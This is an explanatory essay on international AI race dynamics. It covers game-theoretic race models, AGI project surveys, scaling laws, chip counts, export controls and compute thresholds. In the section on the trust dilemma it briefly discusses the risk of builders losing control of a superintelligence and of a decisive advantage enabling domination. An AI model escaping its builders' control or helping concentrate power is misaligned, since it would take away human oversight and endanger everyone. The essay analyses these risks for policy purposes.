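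Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) compete in a field where μ = 2, one with a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2. With no information, both choose full safety, and the stronger team wins without a disaster. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the weaker 0.6, so the stronger wins with a 20% chance of disaster. With public information, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

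Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If the weaker team's capability is 0.1 instead, and the stronger team's is 1.2, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk when it doesn't know its rival's capability. When it does know, it sees a gap of 1.1 and takes every precaution.

To compare the three conditions fairly, one has to average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

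| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having no information is never more dangerous than having private or public information. Public information is safer than private information when enmity is below its maximum and skill matters little, while private information is safer when skill matters a lot. With two teams and enmity (e) of 0.5, private information becomes safer once the importance of skill (μ) passes about 1.67. At maximum enmity, the two are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous above that.

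The reason is that when capabilities are private, only weak teams gamble, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. This soon becomes very unlikely as μ rises, because all n teams would have to be weak independently. When capabilities are public, two teams with similar capabilities are enough to create danger, however strong they both are.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% with no information, from 33% to 67% with private information, and from 42% to 67% with public information. The exception is when information is private and skill matters most. The risk then falls, because the winner out of five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner out of two. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, it drops from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

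If a dozen countries could build strong AI, the danger would therefore come partly from the number of competitors, even if each was sensible. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity, for example by sharing technology or merging projects, and favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little. They were more cautious about information, suggesting that teams be encouraged to share it when skill and enmity are both low and to keep it secret when either is higher, though they admitted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

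Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for an actual AI race, so these percentages aren't estimates of anything real. The model also leaves out luck, because the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and adding chance to the model changes the advice.

### What happens when the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues but made winning a matter of probability. Two states race, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much more likely it is to win. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 50% when m = 0, 62% when m = 5 and over 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

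Lower decisiveness nearly always makes the race safer, because a state that can't gain much of an advantage from recklessness has little reason to be reckless. It also reverses the ranking of private and public information. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At high decisiveness, rivals who learn that they are level cut their precautions. At lower decisiveness, they respond much less strongly, and the benefit of identifying rivals who are hopelessly behind, and who then stop competing, outweighs the harm. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

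The early history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it had begun to spend heavily. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would not succeed. Publicity helps in cases like this, where one side is far behind and the other doesn't know it.

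Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same problem in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US air force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper concludes that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Sputnik, by contrast, intensified competition by showing publicly that the two sides were close, which led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a satellite programme he had let drift. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

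These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it. Khrushchev was bluffing, which neither the private nor the public condition allows for, and building a thousand missiles is not the same as cutting corners on safety. There are also examples on the other side, such as the Soviet bomb, which was built in secret and drew a severe American response when it was discovered.

If the model is right, the best time for states to share information about their AI progress is early, while nobody is sure which methods will work. Once success looks close and small leads look decisive, sharing the same information could make matters worse, but that is also when governments are most likely to start asking for it. The paper treats the expectation of fast progress as a rough sign that people believe a race is decisive. In 2023 it cited excitement about language models as an example of hype, noting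 that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Leading developers now plan on AI that improves AI, so by that measure the period in which disclosure is harmless may already be ending.

In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests do damage too, both states took fewer precautions, because each received only part of the benefit of its own care. The model therefore suggests that a race in which every competitor runs dangerous experiments along the way is worse than one with a single dangerous moment at the end.

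States could also exchange something other than progress reports. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain enforces itself because each side gains by keeping it. When the prize for winning is large, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers a laggard's decision to use a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. The dangerous case is a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy, and a report showing that it is behind is unlikely to calm it.

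### Whether states would choose to race at all

In all these models the competitors are already racing and choose only how much care to take. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether competitors would want to start racing at all. They dispute the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. They accept its two main assumptions, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these assumptions make racing a very bad choice.

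A country that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first. The rival could avoid this only if its enemies didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if the race was so close that its enemies still hoped to win. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be a catastrophe if its builders lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as any other country's.

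Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with a simple game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, since holding back earns 10 rather than 2 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which of them occurs depends on what each state believes about the other.

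The prisoner's dilemma differs in one payoff. Suppose a state that races alone gets 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 10. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has even more to gain by racing.

In the first game, if p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, though, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

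Their example shows how quickly this breaks down without trust. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build its own, even though it knows this may destroy humanity.

The number of countries matters too. If a single racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a state's decision to hold back depends on how likely all the others are to do the same. With ten possible competitors, each independently 80% likely to hold back, that probability is about 10.7%, just below the threshold. So even if two superpowers could easily trust each other, a race may start if strong AI could come from almost anywhere.

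Whether the first game describes the real world depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set this gain at only 2 because they think the dangers of racing would fall on the winner as well, and because they assume that states want security more than domination. These assumptions seem more fragile than the mathematics. A government that wants to dominate would set the gain higher. So might a leader who expected to control the AI personally and was attracted by the concentration of power. A government that thought its engineers had solved the control problem would worry less about the risk that applies to every country equally.

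Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the opposing view. He argues that AI development is a "structural tragedy" of the same type as the prisoner's dilemma if each party does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. He gives computer-checked proofs that these two conditions are enough to make universal racing the only equilibrium. The proofs can't show that governments actually have these payoffs, which is where he disagrees with Katzke and Futerman. Dasdan also compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable to agreement on most of them.

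Cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated, because a state that cheats can expect to be punished later. A decisive breakthrough would remove that deterrent if it let the winner dominate the world, since no one could then punish it. Belief in a sudden takeoff therefore makes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma harder to sustain.

If the race is a trust dilemma, states mainly need to know whether the others are racing. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge is useless by itself, and they need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. Neither case requires them to publish how capable their best AI systems are, which is the disclosure that raised the risk in the 2013 model. A government could in principle prove that it has no superintelligence project, or show its rivals how its safety procedures work, without revealing how far ahead or behind it is.

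In practice, it is difficult to disclose one fact without giving away others. Truman managed it in September 1949, when he announced the Soviet atomic explosion without saying how the United States had detected it. He said Americans were entitled to as much information about atomic energy as national security allowed. An inspected state has less control over what it reveals. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security.

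Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might avoid this problem, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. The project would need the largest data centres, which other countries can already see from above. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the runs much smaller. A breakthrough by a small team with modest hardware, as Yudkowsky imagined, would leave states unable to tell whether their rivals were holding back, and in a trust dilemma that uncertainty is enough to start the race.

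## From counting projects to counting chips (2017–2024)

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely, but nobody had counted the real competitors when the model appeared. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, was the first to try. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects trying to build AGI, with a presence in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries.

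Most of the 37 countries probably had no chance of building the first strong AI, and much of the evidence for this is in the surveys themselves. If all 37 had had a chance, it would be hard to dismiss the literal claim that strong AI could emerge anywhere.

### What the project surveys counted

The researchers searched the web, the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and the journal and conference proceedings of the small academic field that calls itself AGI research. They recorded each project's location, size, and stated goals, and whether it had military connections. A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any sign of activity since the start of 2018, even if it had publicly disbanded in 2019.

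The apparent growth from 45 projects to 72 came mostly from better searching. Of the 39 projects that first appeared in the second survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. When Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected the earlier list, they counted at least 70 projects in 36 countries, so the field had hardly grown in three years.

The country totals include countries that led no project. The second survey counted 37 countries, but its summary chart shows the flags of only 23, because it gives each project one flag, for the country that leads it. The other 14, including Germany, Israel, South Korea and Singapore, were counted because a project led from elsewhere had an office or a partner institution there. The Human Brain Project alone, a European research consortium with its headquarters in Switzerland, was present in 19 countries. Ethiopia was counted because of its link to OpenCog, an open-source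 project. Similarly, only 14 of the 30 countries in the first survey led a project.

Counting only large projects reduces the number of countries further. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest were apparently one person's hobby. The largest employed over a hundred people. Only four projects counted as large: DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, both in Lausanne. Thirty-seven countries had some connection with an AGI project, 23 led at least one, and three led a large one. The two Lausanne projects were trying to simulate brains, and neither went on to produce a leading AI model.

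The survey team used only published information, mostly in English, so it treated its totals as a lower bound. It also found six projects that had existed in 2017 but left no public trace at the time, and guessed that it had missed about as many in 2020. The language limit matters most for China, which led five of the 72 projects. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined scientific papers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that could lead to AGI, and CSET concluded that China's stated aim of building it was genuine.

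A bigger problem is that the surveys counted declared intentions. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was already too popular to survey project by project, so the researchers included only deep learning teams that said they were trying to build AGI. They excluded Google Brain on the ground that it focused on narrower AI, yet several of its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Anyone using the survey to guess where strong AI would come from would have watched dozens of irrelevant projects and missed one of the field's most important groups.

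The surveys also supported two opposite conclusions about policy. The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, and most of the others were in allied countries, which Baum thought could make it easier to set rules. But 33 projects published at least some of their code, so people anywhere could build on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues mentioned the worry that AGI could come from anywhere with "sufficient research talent" and "modest computing resources". If modest computers were enough, the open code would matter more than the concentration of projects. The surveys could not settle this because they measured size mainly by staff numbers and did not record each project's computing power.

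### When a crash programme becomes worthwhile

A wealthy government might also overtake all the existing projects. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asked when such an attempt would be worthwhile, and compared AI with nuclear physics. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at once.

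Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway", when the main theoretical discoveries are in place and a huge engineering effort could build strong AI within several years. They note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build.

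As long as AGI looks distant, a government loses little by supporting open research and international rules. Once its advisers say that enough money would produce AGI in a few years, it has strong reason to start spending, stop sharing, and suspect that its rivals have had the same advice. It may start its own programme first, even if it is unsure that the advice is right. International rules that seemed stable for years could therefore collapse quite quickly, even if no government's character or aims had changed. Governments can also get the timing wrong. The American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on something like AGI between 1983 and 1993, long before anyone knew how to build it.

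Levin and Maas thought the world was most likely still approaching the runway, but they took two other possibilities seriously. The runway might already have arrived, if making existing models larger was enough. Or there might never be one, if a single unexpected discovery made existing hardware sufficient for strong AI. Only in this last case, which is close to Sandberg's hardware overhang, would a crash programme be useless and outsiders have nothing to watch. Levin and Maas considered it unlikely because comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the human genome, had all needed large-scale engineering.

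Levin and Maas suggested several signs that the runway was near, such as a list of well-defined sub-problems, quick feedback from experiments, and a known relationship between research inputs and results. They also recommended watching the behavior of well-informed people. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year in funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that those companies would be spending far more on AI if anyone had a convincing plan.

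Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in a single quarter of 2026, an annual rate of over $22 billion. That is more than a quarter of the Manhattan Project figure, though some of it pays for serving customers. Levin and Maas had assumed that the private sector could not afford to spend on the scale of a crash programme, but companies have approached that scale over several years, mostly in public view. Openness did decline, but the companies themselves chose to disclose less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. A state crash programme is still possible, but it would now have to compete with these companies for chips and staff, or take over the companies.

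### Scaling laws

The companies were willing to spend so much partly because of scaling laws, which gave them the relationship between inputs and results that Levin and Maas had been looking for. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad its predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute.

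In its simplest form the relationship is

loss = L + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute used in training and L is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never perfectly predictable. The constants a and b come from experiments. For b, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093, while a well-known 2022 study from DeepMind found 0.154 using different data. With the lower value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much compute. With the higher value, tenfold compute removes about 30%, and halving takes a factor of 90.

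These returns diminish steeply but predictably. A company can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the results of a run a hundred times larger before paying for it. Research ideas could not be forecast this way, but investors who did not know where the next big insight would come from could still put money into chips with some confidence.

The DeepMind study, usually known as "Chinchilla" after the model it described, also corrected the advice from Kaplan's team to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. The Chinchilla team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

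A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. Pilz and colleagues warn that a model's measured performance can improve smoothly while practical abilities appear abruptly. But scaling laws clearly implied that, if compute was the main ingredient, people who wanted to know which countries could build the most capable models should count each country's chips.

### The arithmetic of one large training run

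The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 100 days, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second. That is about 40% of the theoretical maximum for the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which was the standard chip for this work in 2023. Chips never reach their maximum in practice because they spend some time waiting for data from one another.

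A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must perform 10^26 ÷ 8.64 million, or about 1.16×10^19, operations per second. At 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, that takes about 29,000 chips.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 chips would need about 43 megawatts, as much as some 36,000 American households. Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, so hardware for the smaller cluster would cost about $1 billion.

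A developer could use only 2,900 chips, which would need just 4.3 megawatts, but the run would take 1,000 days. Methods improve so quickly that the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. By contrast, all of Colossus could have done the run in about two weeks.

This rules out a hobbyist or a university department, but it doesn't rule out many rich countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about one in 590 of them. A country with 1% of the world's stock would have enough for five such runs at once, if it could gather the chips in one place and take them from their other users.

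Frontier training runs keep needing more computing power, however. A run of 10^27 operations over the same 100 days needs about 290,000 chips and 430 megawatts, which is more than Colossus had in March 2025. The world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so a national stockpile that looks large one year may soon be too small for a frontier training run.

### Which countries have the chips

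The most recent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where many of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China made itself), and about 18% elsewhere. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

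In an earlier count by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been important in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. China's 15% describes known clusters, while the 10% in the later count describes chips acquired over several years, so the two figures don't show a decline. In both counts, the United States is far ahead of China, and China is well ahead of any other single country.

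Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government outside the United States may find that most of the AI hardware on its territory belongs to one of them.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, and at the top of the range, more than half. The median number of smuggled chips would be enough for more than 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations, so China's disadvantage is in how many runs of that size it can do and how much larger its runs can be.

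China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects China's leading chip designer, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The United States doesn't control every stage of the supply chain, though. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade that stopped its production would cut off new supplies to everyone and make existing stocks more important. The present distribution of chips might then last for years.

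### How far better methods weaken the link

All of this assumes that a given capability keeps needing the same amount of compute, but that amount has been falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months.

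The width of that interval makes an enormous difference. Applied to the run that needs 29,000 chips today, it gives these requirements for a model of the same quality:

| Compute requirement halves every | Chips needed after 2 years | Chips needed after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1,000 | 37 |
| 8 months | 3,600 | 450 |
| 14 months | 8,800 | 2,700 |

In four years, a small company in almost any country could match today's largest models if the top row is right, but doing so would still take a large data centre if the bottom row is right. Later work has not narrowed the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared successive models in Meta's LLaMA family and estimated that the same capability needed four or five times less compute each year, faster than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of about 2.8. But its ranges ran from no improvement to a factor of ten, and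 it had too little data to test whether progress is the same for small and large training runs.

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, removing the improvements one by one from a small modern model should greatly reduce its efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues ran this experiment and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Including improvements from other people's research still left the total below a hundredfold.

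Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that transformers replaced, at different sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extended the trend to a typical large training budget of 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to about 350 times. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together explained 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both improvements help large developers much more than small ones.

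Suppose a new method makes each unit of compute eight times as useful to a small developer and 350 times as useful to a rival with 10,000 times the budget. The rival's advantage grows from 10,000-fold to more than 400,000-fold, even though both know the method. Yudkowsky imagined almost the reverse, a situation in which one good idea lets a small team overtake everybody.

Scale may also affect who notices a good idea. A change that greatly improves a huge model may barely help a small one, or even make it worse. A team with 50 chips could invent the successor to the transformer and abandon it after disappointing tests.

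These results come from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters, and are extrapolated a long way to reach 2023 levels of compute. A slightly different exponent would change the multipliers considerably. The study also leaves out progress since 2023, including models that reason at length before answering, whose reasoning is equivalent, by another estimate, to a tenfold increase in training compute. The results are also more informative about who leads than about how quickly others can follow. If transformers match an enormous LSTM with a 350th of the compute, that saving is also available to developers who only want to match the LSTM.

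But the study does weaken any forecast that simply extends the eight-month halving. If a series of ever-larger models always needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer, it shows a single gain and then no progress when measured against that transformer. Measured against LSTMs, the same series appears to improve by 63% a year. Part of the halving may therefore reflect how inefficiently an obsolete design would use modern amounts of compute, and somebody copying today's best models could save much less than the table suggests.

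Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Splitting the 29,000-chip run between ten sites would leave each with 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts. Communication is the main difficulty, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step. If a full update contains two trillion bytes and the sites have a 100-gigabit link, sending it takes 160 seconds. With steps of ten seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. If each site instead trains separately for 500 steps before the results are combined, communication adds only about 3% to the time, though the model may learn less from each step.

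This makes a training run less tied to any one place, but the run still needs as many chips across ten small sites as it would at one large site. Splitting a run this way helps a country that has enough chips but cannot power them all in one location, or a group of countries that want to pool their chips.

### Who gets there first, and who follows

Pilz and colleagues combined these trends in a simple model, p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware efficiency (f_h), and that compute produces a level of performance, p, that depends on algorithmic efficiency (f_a). As both improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper (the "access effect") and a given budget buys better performance (the "performance effect").

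The performance effect also helps leaders, but people often notice only the access effect. Training a system to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Seen on its own, this drop suggests that leaders soon lose their advantage.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, combined with hardware whose performance per dollar doubles every two years, cuts the cost of a fixed capability to about a quarter each year. A capability that costs $1 billion at first costs $250 million after one year, about $16 million after three, and just under $1 million after five. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget therefore reaches the same capability five years after the leader. By then the leader, still spending $1 billion, has the equivalent of a thousand times its original budget. Leaders also spend more each year. GPT-3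 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

The same reasoning can roughly convert a national lead in chips into a lead in time. The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China's stock grows as fast as the world's and its algorithms improve at the central rate, its effective computing power rises more than ninefold a year and reaches the present American level in about eleven months. If China stopped acquiring chips, better algorithms alone would take it there in just under two years. This rough estimate assumes that both countries know the same methods and devote the same share of their compute to their biggest projects. It suggests that even a large advantage in hardware may put a country only a year or two ahead, which leaves little time to negotiate.

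The model by Pilz and colleagues distinguishes the first appearance of a dangerous capability from its later spread. The first developer is likely to be one of the few with the most compute, whom governments can identify in advance, but almost anyone could eventually follow. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommended that governments oversee the largest developers and use the time before the capability spreads to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before less capable models can exploit them. They thought this would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

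They also listed ways in which the pattern can fail. If extra performance stops being useful beyond some point, everyone else catches up with the leaders. A developer that publishes a model's parameters removes the cost of training for everybody, and a spy who steals them does the same for one recipient. Large developers also keep their best methods secret, which slows the spread. Some dangerous capabilities may need little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A specialised biological model of that size could appear in many countries, and the calculation about 29,000 chips would not apply to it.

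### Controls on chips and thresholds for training

Governments began acting on the link between compute and capability in October 2022, when the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips suit export controls much better than ideas or code do because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and nearly all those companies depend on American technology or are in countries allied with the United States. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

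The first version of the rules covered chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data very quickly. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed and restricted those chips as well. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have capped sales to most countries. This would have been the closest to a chip policy for a breakthrough that could happen anywhere, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Renting chips in other countries remained an obvious way round the controls until a US rule of November 2026 required licences for it.

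The controls probably help to explain why China's share of the world's chips is larger than its share of computing power, though the smuggling estimates show how many chips still get through. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the controls may also slow China's algorithmic progress, because its researchers have fewer chances to discover what works only at large scale. But a shortage of chips also gives them a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer. The controls are a policy for staying ahead, which is different from avoiding a race. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead can make the leader more careful, but greater enmity makes everyone less careful. Export controls may well increase both the lead and the enmity.

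Other rules used compute to decide which domestic developers the government would oversee. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature used the same 10^26 threshold in a safety bill, SB 1047, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but focused on safety plans and reporting serious incidents.

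The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, set a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size takes 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts for 100 days, so the European threshold covers developers that fall below the American ones.

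A fixed threshold identifies frontier developers well when a government adopts it, but it becomes less accurate every year. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would have needed only 10^25 by early 2026. The threshold would still cover the most capable new models, because their developers keep spending more, but it would no longer cover everyone who could match the old ones. It can also miss models that gain their abilities from distillation or from long reasoning after training. AlphaFold would have fallen below even the order's special threshold for biological models by a factor of about a thousand. Lowering the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress would eventually bring in universities and small companies, most of which are doing nothing dangerous.

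### Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberately or by accident. They also agreed that many of the risks were international and called for cooperation. The United States and China both signed, two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China.

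The list of signatories was broader than a count of chips would suggest. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, although none of them was likely to train a frontier model, and they had an interest in what such models might do once they spread. Of the 23 countries that led an AGI project in the 2020 survey, 14 signed for themselves and the European Union covered another five. Iceland, Iran, Pakistan and Russia did not sign. Their absence would matter a great deal if any small team could build strong AI. If it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, Russia is probably the only serious gap, and it was a long way from the frontier in 2023.

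The signatories promised to identify shared risks, build up the scientific evidence and develop their own policies, cooperating where appropriate. They did not agree to limit training runs, allow inspections or tell one another about a breakthrough. The summit's most lasting result was a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. It gave governments a common account of what AI could do, although it had to rely largely on what companies chose to publish.

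## How close other countries have come to the American frontier (2025–2026)

Epoch AI found that China's best models lagged the American ones by an average of 7 months between January 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag was usually shorter than the eleven months or so that China's share of the world's computing power would suggest. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier in those years came from the United States.

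Two Chinese models caused particular alarm abroad. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both came closer to the frontier than the average Chinese model, but neither reached it.

### How test scores become months

These lags come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark wouldn't work for long, because new models soon get nearly everything right on old tests, while old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. The index therefore gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and each model a capability C. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

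1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the published results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should get half the questions right. R1, at 139.7, should get about 11%, and K3, at 157.3, about 81%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

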